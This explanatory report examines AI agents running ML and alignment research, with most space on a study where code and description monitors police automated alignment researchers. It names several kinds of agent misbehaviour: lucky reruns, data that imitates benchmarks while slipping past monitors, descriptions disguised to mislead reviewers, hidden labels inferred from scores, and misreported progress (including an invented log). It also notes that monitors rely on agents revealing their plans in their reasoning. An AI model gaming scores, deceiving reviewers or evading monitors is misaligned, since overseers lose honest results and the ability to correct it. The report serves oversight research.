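It is unclear how much the written predictions helped, because Jain and Linares ran only one search on each of two problems and didn't compare the loop with a version that had no predictions. In both searches, the history shown to the agent contained only earlier settings and scores. The agent therefore couldn't reread its hypotheses, and the reasons in the log were useful mainly to the people checking it.

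### Sharing findings between agents

With several agents on a project, each one also needs to know what the others have learned. In Anthropic's project on training a strong model with a weak teacher, Wen and colleagues tried three arrangements:

- A database of findings that agents could search by keyword.
- A remote search service, meant to let agents explore the database more freely.
- A full copy of all findings in each agent's own workspace.

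The local copies worked best. Keyword search returns only what an agent already knows to ask for, and the agents sent short, keyword-like queries to the more flexible service too. With the files at hand, they could browse and came across relevant findings they wouldn't have thought to look for. Wen and colleagues compare this to researchers who read widely and notice connections that a targeted search would miss. The result comes from development runs that they did not validate at full scale, so local copies are only a reasonable default. That might also change as a project grows, since Safdar and Saadeldin's agent struggled with the log of a single project.

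The Sutro Group's *Tooling* describes nearly the opposite practice within each round. The lead agent gives every subagent a different approach, and no subagent sees another's results until they reach the shared list of discoveries. Neither group tested its choice against the other's. Sharing saves agents from repeating each other's work, but isolation is better when a team wants several independent answers to the same question, because an agent that has read another agent's mistaken conclusion may build on it.

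### When the files are there and the agent departs from them

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried four times to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper, with agents doing nearly all the work. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluation, revisions and outlines, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. The agents on each project used one folder as shared memory. Each agent received a list of the folder's files and chose which to read.

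Three of the four attempts failed. The fourth, on detecting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Trehan and Chopra had picked that idea partly because it was easy to carry out. The detection method didn't work, and the paper became a study of why it failed.

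Some of the problems came from forgetting. The coding agent invented its own settings instead of looking up the planned ones, and it incorrectly called functions it had written earlier. When drafting the paper, it relied on recent files and neglected the original idea, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation. Trehan and Chopra added a settings file to every task and had the agent end each session by adding a log entry that covered the work done, decisions with their reasons, and files changed. The agent could not overwrite or summarise earlier entries.

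They also banned "next steps" from these logs, whereas Anthropic's February guide directs a new session to that heading. A list of next steps saves time when the goal is fixed, as it was for the Boltzmann solver, but in open-ended research it can commit a new session to a plan that the latest results have undermined.

Drift, a gradual departure from the plan towards something simpler, did more damage than forgetting. Trehan and Chopra list drift among the main causes of all three failures, but they list memory problems as a main cause only in the project that succeeded. In one failed project, the plan called for a particular kind of tree search, a method that looks ahead through possible actions, but training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. The agent treated this as a bug and substituted a more standard method. The plan was still in the folder, unchanged, and an evaluating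 agent later pointed out that the project's name no longer described what the code did.

Meiklejohn's *The Safeguards Have to Run* reports a less obvious case from a project on recognising different performances of the same song. The research plan had a rule to keep training and test material apart, but the agent's code let the same performance appear in both. Anyone reading only the plan would have thought the test was sound.

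Trehan and Chopra's evaluating agents also tended to announce success when an experiment had clearly failed. They traced this to the evaluators' reliance on the coding agent's reports instead of the raw logs. The study was small, covering four ideas without controlled comparisons, and it used models from 2025, so current models may well drift less. Better models will not fully solve the evaluators' problem, though, because they still can't recover a fact that the report left out.

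### An invented log entry

Suppose the team from the warmth experiment is now training a chatbot on replies that disagree warmly with users who are wrong. The team measures the sycophancy gap, which is the extra errors the model makes when a user states a false belief. Before this training, the warm model had a gap of 4.0 percentage points. The entry below is for one of five planned seeds. The entry and all the numbers in this example are invented.

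| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | warm-disagree-03 |
| Code version | commit 4e1c7a2 |
| Data version | warm-disagree, version 3 |
| Seed | 3 (planned: 1 to 5) |
| Hypothesis | Examples of warm disagreement reduce the sycophancy gap |
| Prediction | The average gap falls to 3.2 points or less; anything higher counts as failure |
| Result | 1.1 points |
| Reason for exclusion | Leave out of the average until rescored. 100 of 1,000 answers were too long for the judge, and the script counted them as correct |

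The other four seeds have no missing answers, and their gaps are 3.4, 3.9, 3.6 and 3.3 points. The average is 3.55, so the prediction failed on the valid runs. The entry has to give the reason for the exclusion so that a reader can tell it from a case where an agent dropped a seed because its score was inconvenient.

At the end of the day, the agent writes in the progress file, "All five seeds finished. Gap below baseline in every run, best 1.1. Next: more seeds." The agent has reported seed 3 as the best run, but its real gap is unknown until someone rescores the 100 answers. The agent has also left out the failed prediction.

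The next morning, a second session reads only that summary. It averages all five results, gets 3.06 points, and reports that the new data cut the gap by almost a quarter. That figure would also have passed the test in the prediction, which the session hasn't seen. It then picks the model from seed 3 as the starting point for further training because that run looks best. The scoring script still counts overlong answers as correct, so if the agent goes on to optimize for the score, it will be rewarded for making the chatbot long-winded.

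The session also runs the extra seeds. The folder now contains version 4 of the data, and the summary didn't mention a version, so the agent trains on the new file and pools all ten runs as one experiment. If the agent had opened the log, it would have rescored 100 answers first.

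## Can agents enforce a project's research rules?

An agent can depart from a written plan, as Trehan and Chopra's failed projects showed, so something has to check the work against the rules and reject it when it breaks them. The most detailed published case of agents enforcing rules on other agents' experiments is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Anthropic's August study of ten alignment failures. It builds on the weak-to-strong project by Wen and colleagues.

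Chen and colleagues have since retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure. They also added "largely" to their August conclusion that the methods preserved general capabilities. The main figures are unchanged.

The agents in this study run whole projects, so most of its results concern full delegation. But the pipeline also includes models that only check other agents' proposals and reject the bad ones, which is a large part of a project manager's job.

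### From the briefing to the leaderboard

Each project addresses one alignment failure in one target model, a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five automated alignment researchers (AARs) work on it in parallel. AARs are agents, here running on Claude Opus 4.8, that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments by themselves. They stop after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stop rising.

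Before the AARs start, four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 survey the literature. One covers general safety training methods, another covers methods for the specific failure being studied, a third covers that failure's causes and the pitfalls of measuring it, and the last covers recent related work. For each method, they write a short recipe that another agent could follow. The AARs can add entries later.

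Each AAR then gets a briefing that defines the failure as a specific behaviour, lists the three to five benchmarks that make up the score, and gives the target model's current result on each. It also sets out the hard rules: no benchmark data in training, no training data from a larger model, one trained model per attempt, and about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The AAR learns from the briefing that its result will be retested on a hidden benchmark, but not which one.

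The AAR reads the survey and the other agents' results, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice as a short paper. This frozen method description explains the motivation, cites at least five related works, and specifies the training objective, data and settings. The software locks the text under a permanent identifier before training begins and publishes it unchanged with the score afterwards, so the agent can't later claim that the experiment was testing a different idea.

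However, in the frozen description, the agent explains why the method should work but not how well, so it makes no prediction that a bad result could contradict. Jain and Linares's spacecraft agent, by contrast, had to name a numerical threshold for failure. Freezing 150 descriptions also doesn't stop a team from reporting only the luckiest result.

Two monitors then decide whether the method may run. The code monitor, which is also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the actual program. It approves the method only if no training data comes from the AAR or any other frontier model, no larger model generates data, and the program uses no benchmark data in any form. Without these conditions, an AAR could write good answers itself and train the small model to copy them, and the score wouldn't measure how well the method works.

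The description monitor compares the same code with the frozen description. It rejects the method if the code does something materially different or if the description omits a detail that a reader would need to repeat the run. An approval covers only the exact code that the monitors read, so the agent must apply again after any edit. The evaluator will not score unapproved code.

The evaluator is a separate program that takes the trained model and returns only summary scores. The held-out data belongs to another user account on the machine, and file permissions stop the AARs from reading it. Chen and colleagues wanted a barrier that didn't depend on trusting the agents. This was sensible because Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could cheat by extracting test labels from a remote service.

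The evaluator also runs a capability check, which rejects methods that badly damage the model's general abilities. Results go to a shared forum with a copy of the code, and a leaderboard ranks them so that the AARs can build on each other's work. After the run, other models scan the transcripts for cheating.

Ordinary software handles much of this enforcement, including the file permissions, the time limit and the refusal to score unapproved code. Only the two monitors and the final scan use language models.

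### How one benchmark can bring the score to zero

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measure how much of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score the method closes:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

They combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the total is zero.

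Suppose a model scores 40%, 50% and 60% on three benchmarks before training, and 88%, 90% and 60% after. The method has closed 0.8 of the gap to a perfect score on the first two benchmarks and none of it on the third. The ordinary average of these fractions is about 0.53, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0, which is zero. An agent scored by the geometric mean therefore can't do well by neglecting the hardest benchmark.

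The drawback is that the total becomes very sensitive near zero. If the model happens to answer one more question correctly on the last benchmark, its score there rises to 60.5% and the share closed rises to 0.0125. The product is then 0.008 and its cube root is 0.2, so one extra correct answer out of 600 raises the total from 0% to 20%.

One benchmark that barely improves can also hide progress on the others. On sycophancy, the best method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but only 26% in total, so the remaining benchmark must have moved by less than a tenth.

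Chen and colleagues also had a team of AARs optimize for a single benchmark of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model processes). The team's method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% and minus 12% on two related ones. The researchers then assigned each of three teams of eight AARs a different jailbreak benchmark to optimize for. All three teams raised their scores on their own benchmark, but on the benchmarks they hadn't optimized for, the average change was within three percentage points of zero.

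These agents never saw a test question, so they could not memorize the test. The single-benchmark runs show that an agent in this position can still learn what a particular benchmark rewards, although Chen and colleagues argue that it "cannot overfit a benchmark". Improvements carried over only when the runs used several different benchmarks.

### What the agents achieved

The table gives the best result for each failure. The human column shows the highest safety score of any human idea, regardless of damage to general capabilities.

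| Alignment failure | Best agent method | Best human idea | Human ideas submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0% | 5 |
| Deception | 82% | 68% | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 15% | 3 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% | 7 |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% | 4 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | – | 0 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 23% | 1 |
| Hallucination | 40% | – | 0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | – | 0 |
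| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% | 4 |

The top method on each leaderboard also beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks. Some of these were harder tests than others. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out test was an unused part of a benchmark that the AARs were already optimizing for. For prompt injection, it was a different kind of task, in which the model uses tools.

Chen and colleagues then audited the methods with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the worst moment from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For both tests, Chen and colleagues used whichever leading method had the best held-out result. They did not use Petri scores to choose methods, so Petri is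 the cleaner test of the chosen ones.

A higher place on the leaderboard didn't always mean a safer model. In the deception audit, where lower scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, the winner 5.7, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4. A method from the bottom scored 8.1, worse than no training, although its total on the benchmarks was slightly positive. On prompt injection, the winner scored 2.1 and the middle method 2.5. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures and leave the pattern as an open question, but a team choosing between a complicated winner and a simpler method from the middle should probably audit both.

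### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained with three random seeds. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the AARs' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on.

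However, the researchers never saw a score and could not revise the plan they submitted, while the AARs made roughly 150 attempts per failure and learned from each result. The best of 150 noisy scores is also probably partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero. A researcher who could see that the score on one benchmark hadn't changed might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

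Anthropic's announcement makes the difference between agents and people look larger than it was. It reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the winning methods from several runs, but the 20% is an average of all six human ideas, including the bad ones. In a comparison of the best from each group, agents closed 82% of the gap and people closed 68%.

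Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. They propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Cost is one reason to divide the work this way. An AAR uses about $4 of inference an hour, so running five of them for 48 hours costs $960, excluding GPUs. At the $150 an hour Chen and colleagues paid, one idea that takes a person eight hours costs $1,200.

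Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that began from a researcher's idea and 30 that didn't, and the two groups reached similar scores. Giving five AARs five different human ideas widened the search at first, but the agents converged on similar methods after about 20 attempts. Every search could draw on the published literature, so these results show only that adding a human idea at the start made little difference when the agents already had that source of ideas.

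The study is less informative about which parts of the pipeline matter. In single runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23.3% of the gap. It closed 17.1% without the shared forum, 29.4% without internet access but with a saved literature survey, and 20.7% with neither internet access nor the survey. These differences are probably mostly noise, because Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more. None of these tests removed a monitor, so they don't measure how much cheating the monitors prevented.

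### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In the main experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse, which is closer to what a lab would need if it used today's model to align the next one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, a version saved partway through training, before most of Anthropic's alignment training.

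Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

That is impressive for so little data, but the early checkpoint had already had some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 also optimized for the same Petri score that measured its success, so the 65% result had no independent test, which Petri provided in the main experiments. Anthropic calls the winning data roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That procedure presumably has to shape much more than ten behaviours, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much of it an agent could replace.

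In this experiment, Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests or to notice that it was being tested. Two runs, each a week long, on open models of 32 and 72 billion parameters show why such rules matter. In both, twelve AARs tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once.

The ordinary geometric mean across ten behaviours would nearly always be zero, because the models were already safe on some of them and had little room to improve. Chen and colleagues instead took the geometric mean over only the behaviours that improved and multiplied it by the fraction of behaviours that improved. A method that closes half the gap on one behaviour and leaves the other nine unchanged scores 5%.

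On the 32-billion-parameter model, the winning method scored 21.6%. Another method scored 48.0%, but the software rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. If nobody had thought of the refusal rule in advance, the AARs would have produced a less useful model.

The winning method only just passed. The software allowed a refusal score of up to 1.024, and the lower end of the method's confidence interval was exactly 1.024. A search that selects the highest-scoring method that passes tends to end up near the limit of some rule, so any slack in that rule matters.

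### What the capability check misses

The capability check was lenient. It used 300 general-knowledge questions from the benchmark MMLU, 200 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a required format. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's.

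We can work out how large a drop this allows. For a model that answers a fraction *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual approximation puts the interval at *p* plus or minus

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the untrained model gets 150 of 200 questions right, or 75%. The margin is 6.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from 69.0% to 81.0%. Now suppose the trained model gets 125 right, or 62.5%. Its margin is 6.7 points, so its interval reaches up to 69.2%. The intervals barely overlap, so the method passes even though the model has lost a sixth of its correct answers.

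A method fails only when the drop exceeds the two margins added together. For most starting scores, that sum is roughly 11 to 13 points, which matches the range Chen and colleagues give. They say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capabilities are unchanged.

The winning methods did fall within this range. IFEval scores dropped for all ten, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for those targeting prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. The winning method for reward hacking also lost 10 points on GSM8K. All ten passed the check. Anthropic nevertheless announced that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which the check could not establish.

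Any one of the IFEval drops could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. If training had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, ten independent tests would all show drops about one time in a thousand. The tests weren't fully independent, since they used the same prompts and only five starting models. Still, the most likely explanation is that the safety training made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

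An easy improvement would be to test the difference between the two scores directly instead of checking whether two intervals overlap. In the example above, this would catch a drop of about 9 points. Because both models answer the same questions, a program could also compare them question by question. If 40 of the 200 answers changed between right and wrong, a net loss of 14, or 7 points, would then be statistically significant.

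Catching a 5-point drop with the existing rule would take about 1,200 questions. Running that many on every attempt may be too slow, but a team could keep the quick check during the search and run the longer one on the few methods it plans to report.

### The cheating that the monitors found

After each run, Claude Sonnet 5 read the transcripts in pieces, including the agents' written reasoning, and rated each piece from 1 to 5 for suspicion. A rating of 4 or more on any piece flagged the whole transcript. A piece in which an agent considered a shortcut but rejected it got a 3, which was too low to flag the transcript. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the flagged transcripts in full to confirm the cheating.

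The scan found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. The attempts fell into three overlapping categories:

- In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. This is a lucky rerun, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10 cases, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor.
- In 8 cases, it disguised a forbidden plan in order to mislead the reviewer. One agent noticed that its data did what a sycophancy benchmark does and decided that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

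The category counts add up to 44 rather than 39 because some methods belong to more than one category. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None became a reported result.

The true number of violations is probably higher than 39, because Opus 4.8 read only the transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged. It could clear a transcript flagged by mistake, but it couldn't find violations that Sonnet 5 had missed. If Sonnet 5 caught only half the violations, for example, the true figure would be 78 methods, or nearly 5%. To measure how many violations Sonnet 5 misses, a team would have to plant known ones and count how many it flags.

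The scan also depended on the agents being candid in their reasoning. An agent that writes down how it plans to fool the reviewer is much easier to catch than one that only submits a misleading description. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Neither reason is certain to hold for later models.

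AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that optimization pressure concentrates agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, reports difficulty predicting which runs will involve cheating. A low count of cheating in one set of runs is therefore only weak evidence that the count will be low in the next.

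### Which rules need judgement?

An agent can enforce a rule mechanically when a program can check every fact the rule depends on. A program can check whether the code has changed since its approval, whether training exceeded 30 minutes, and whether a process tried to open a forbidden file. It can also do most of the manager's checks in the warmth experiment, such as whether every planned seed has a result. A managing agent can write these checks and run them on every experiment, and it should rarely need to make an exception.

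Most lucky reruns belong in this group, even though Chen and colleagues found them by reading transcripts. The code monitor had nothing to flag because it had already approved the same code. The violation is visible only in the submission history. Software could compare each submission with earlier ones and average the scores of any repeats. An agent could get around this by changing a setting slightly, and then someone would have to decide whether the new version counts as a new method.

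Judgement is also necessary when a rule depends on a word like "materially" or "imitates". In the winning method for deception, for instance, the AAR included training examples with simple format instructions that a program could check, to keep the model obedient. According to the method's description, the idea came from IFEval, one of the three benchmarks in the capability check, but the data doesn't use or imitate any benchmark's questions or phrasing.

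This was probably legitimate, and it gave the method no obvious advantage, since its IFEval score still fell. But it resembles one of the cheating cases, in which an agent planned to stress that its format instructions were generic and did not mirror IFEval's. Careful reviewers could disagree about how close a resemblance is too close.

A language model can make a first decision in such cases, and there is little alternative with 1,601 methods to check. But the code monitor and the AARs were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots, as Dietz's reviewing subagents seem to have done. It would help to use a different model as the monitor and to send borderline cases to a person. People could also read the code and descriptions of the ten winning methods.

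Setting a threshold takes judgement too, even if a program applies it. The capability check worked as Chen and colleagues designed it, and it passed ten models that had probably become worse at following instructions. Whether that decline is acceptable in exchange for a less deceptive model depends on what the model is for.

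## How good are agents at proposing the next experiment?

The best evidence that agents can propose good experiments comes from Anthropic's weak-to-strong project of April 2026, in which Wen and colleagues gave nine agents a problem and a metric and let them choose the experiments. The agents also wrote the code and analysed the results, so their success reflects more than the quality of their ideas.

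### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People train today's models partly by judging their answers, which will get harder if the models become more capable than their judges. To study this problem now, researchers can replace the people with a small model that labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and then train a larger model on those labels. The aim is for the larger model to perform as well as if the labels had been correct.

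Wen and colleagues used two open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. In the main task, the models had to say which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The measure of success is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student with weak labels} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student with correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

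Suppose the teacher labels 60% of the pairs correctly, and a student trained on correct labels gets 80% right. If a student trained on the teacher's labels reaches 64.6%, it has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, for a PGR of 0.23. If it reaches 79.4%, the PGR is 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

The measure works best when the two models are far apart in accuracy. One point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.2 when the gap is 5 points, so with a small gap random variation could easily look like progress. Wen and colleagues chose their pair of models partly because the gap was large.

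### Nine agents and two researchers

Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research. One method trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, received the code for these methods and a place to share their findings. Each got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools (ways of examining a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. They could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. Within five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method reached 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

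Some of the agents' methods were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. Another, which reached 0.75, kept the half of the examples whose labels best matched the student's own internal grouping of similar texts. Wen and colleagues call the second idea "alien" and say that agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. This is fairly good evidence that agents can propose useful experiments that people would have passed over.

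The comparison between 0.97 and 0.23 is weaker evidence because the two researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The researchers also had less time. If they each worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

Another problem with the 0.97 is that the agents could see their score on the test data after every attempt. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many attempts at a test the agents were optimizing for, and results on data they hadn't worked on are better evidence.

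### Trying the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods to two new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems were correct and whether code was correct. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not to change the methods. According to Anthropic, the top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

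The method did less well in a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, improving the model's score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say the method tested had scored 0.78 in the original search. How the 0.97 method would do at that scale is still unknown.

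The method that failed uses the strong model's preferences to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong, and then corrects those labels. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured these preferences badly, because they asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B. The failure suggests that a team should try an agent's proposals on a second model and dataset early, before the agent has spent a week refining them for the first. It doesn't prove that the agents' ideas are useless for large models, since it was a single attempt with a crude measurement.

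### What made the proposals better

The vague starting directions mattered a lot. Without them, nine agents quickly settled on similar ideas and finished with a score of just under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline.

To measure this loss of variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the entropy of the agents' choices at each point in the search:

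$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p* is the share of agents working on each family of ideas. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is 3.17 bits, the maximum for nine agents. If six work on self-training, two on distillation and one on ensembles, the entropy is 1.22 bits, about as varied as an even split among 2.3 families. If all nine work on self-training, it is zero.

Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions and stayed higher in the team that had them. Entropy is a crude measure here, because two agents with very different ideas about data filtering count as doing the same thing. Wen and colleagues also compared only one team of each kind, so some of the difference in final scores may be luck. However, Chen and colleagues saw the same convergence in their August study, where even starting from human ideas made little difference to the scores.

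Although vague directions help, results were much worse when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few families of ideas, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but didn't work, and agents that had committed to them kept wasting computing time on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have redirected it.

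Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow (propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick test, then train in full) than when they had no prescribed steps. Some ideas rest on an untested assumption. An agent without a fixed workflow would test the assumption in a small experiment and commit to full training only if it held. The evidence on workflows and advance ideas, like the evidence on how agents share findings, comes only from development runs.

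They also argue that an agent choosing the next experiment should read the training logs as well as the score. An idea can score badly just because training became unstable at one setting. A program that selects ideas by score alone might then abandon the whole direction, but an agent that reads the log can correct the setting and try again.

The team working on warm chatbots should therefore probably ask its agent for a few experiments at a time, in directions that people have deliberately kept apart, rather than fifty up front. The agent can then revise its plans after each result. The team can still require a frozen description of each run, because the agent would remain free to change which experiment comes next.

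### Good proposals for the wrong goal

The agents also found four ways to raise the score without making the student learn better from its teacher. They exploited patterns in the data, such as the most common answer to a mathematics problem usually being correct. They trained models with many random seeds, used the one that scored best to train the next generation, and repeated the process. They worked out some of the hidden labels from changes in the score. On the coding task, they ran the code against tests to see whether it was correct, without using the teacher or the student.

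None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught using them and ran the main search on the chat data because it was the hardest to exploit. Testing on harder questions did not reliably expose the tricks, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on those questions.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often agents can ask for a score suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same tricks appeared. Some of the tricks hardly need the scoring service. An agent can run code against tests without submitting anything, and it may need only one submission to confirm that the most common answer is usually right. A very strict limit would also deprive an honest agent of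 the feedback it needs.

A proposal to look for patterns in the data scores very well because it takes few resources and is likely to work, so a person who knows what the score is for has to rule it out.

### Can models predict which experiment will work?

The weak-to-strong agents could try plenty of bad ideas without losing much time because each training run took less than two hours. When runs take days, an agent has to pick good experiments before it sees any results.

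*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang et al., January 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two programs will score higher without running them. It used 895 programs that agents had written for 26 machine-learning competition tasks, paired into 18,438 comparisons. For each pair, the model read both programs and a report on the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

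Running two programs on validation data identified the better one only 72.2% of the time, because validation scores don't perfectly predict final test scores. DeepSeek's predictions took seconds and improved on guessing about half as much as hours of running the programs did. DeepSeek did less well with longer lists, picking the best of five programs 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

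Even a weak predictor is useful if running an experiment takes much more time or compute than proposing one. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that drafts ten candidates and uses the predictions to choose the only one it runs. On five scientific tasks, it reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time a standard agent took.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, published in October, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) also asked newer models to predict how much each change would affect the score. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working programs on eight competition tasks. For half of the changes, the researchers told the models to propose something plausible that would worsen the score, so that the data would include plenty of failures. Five models then predicted the new score from the code and the proposed change.

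Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the five predictors, with an R² of 0.49, and Kimi K3 was the weakest, with 0.13. R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the real outcomes explain, from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Under a simple statistical model, the gain over the average idea from a predictor's top-ranked idea is, on average, √R² times the gain from the best idea. That is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

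Opus 5.5 also predicted correctly whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, but the success rates that Bansal and colleagues report imply that somebody who knew only whether each idea was meant to help or harm could have been right up to about 74% of the time. An agent managing a real project chooses among ideas that are all meant to help, which is probably harder than judging a mix of the two kinds.

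All five models underestimated large effects. For example, when asked for a harmful change to a program that identifies dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra suggested a much stronger penalty on the complexity of the initial classifier. Opus 5.5 predicted a large loss, but the change produced a large gain. An agent that runs only the ideas with a high predicted gain will miss some of the best ones.

The success rate of proposals depended heavily on the model. When asked for an improvement, Claude Fable 5.1 delivered one 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. These rates are probably higher than a team would see late in a project, because the starting programs were average competition entries with a lot of room for improvement. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so noise decided some close cases.

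They found no sign that models were too optimistic about their own ideas, which is encouraging because a managing agent has to rank its own proposals. *rTaste* (2026) is less encouraging. Its agents read a new paper, proposed five small experiments with a threshold for success, and ranked them before running any. There was no evidence that the top-ranked experiment was better than the one the agents had written first. Teams of agents also did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent.

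### Past results help, but forecasts can mislead

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) studied proposals for training small language models from scratch, which is closer to what an AI lab does. GPT-6-sol's proposals made the result worse 52.5% of the time on ordinary language models, which write one token after another, and 38.9% of the time on diffusion models, which refine a whole stretch of text in several passes. After GPT-6-sol had read 300 records of earlier experiments, these figures fell to 29.6% and zero. But its average gain on the ordinary models barely changed, so the records seem to have helped it avoid bad ideas more than find very good ones.

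*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) supports the use of such records with evidence from more than 2,600 experiments in nine research settings. Giving models the results of earlier experiments in the same setting improved the rank correlation between their predictions and the real outcomes by 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. This could help more than switching models or having the model reason for longer. When agents used the predictions over several rounds of research, the best gain they found rose by 15.8%. A well-kept run log is therefore also useful for choosing new experiments.

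Forecasts become less reliable when an agent optimizes for them. Lin and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write better proposals and used another model's forecasts as the reward, because running every proposal would have taken more than a million GPU-hours. When the forecasting model worked from a fixed set of records, its rankings eventually became worse than random because the proposals had drifted towards ideas it overrated. They largely fixed this by regularly running the proposals with the highest forecasts and adding the real results to the records.

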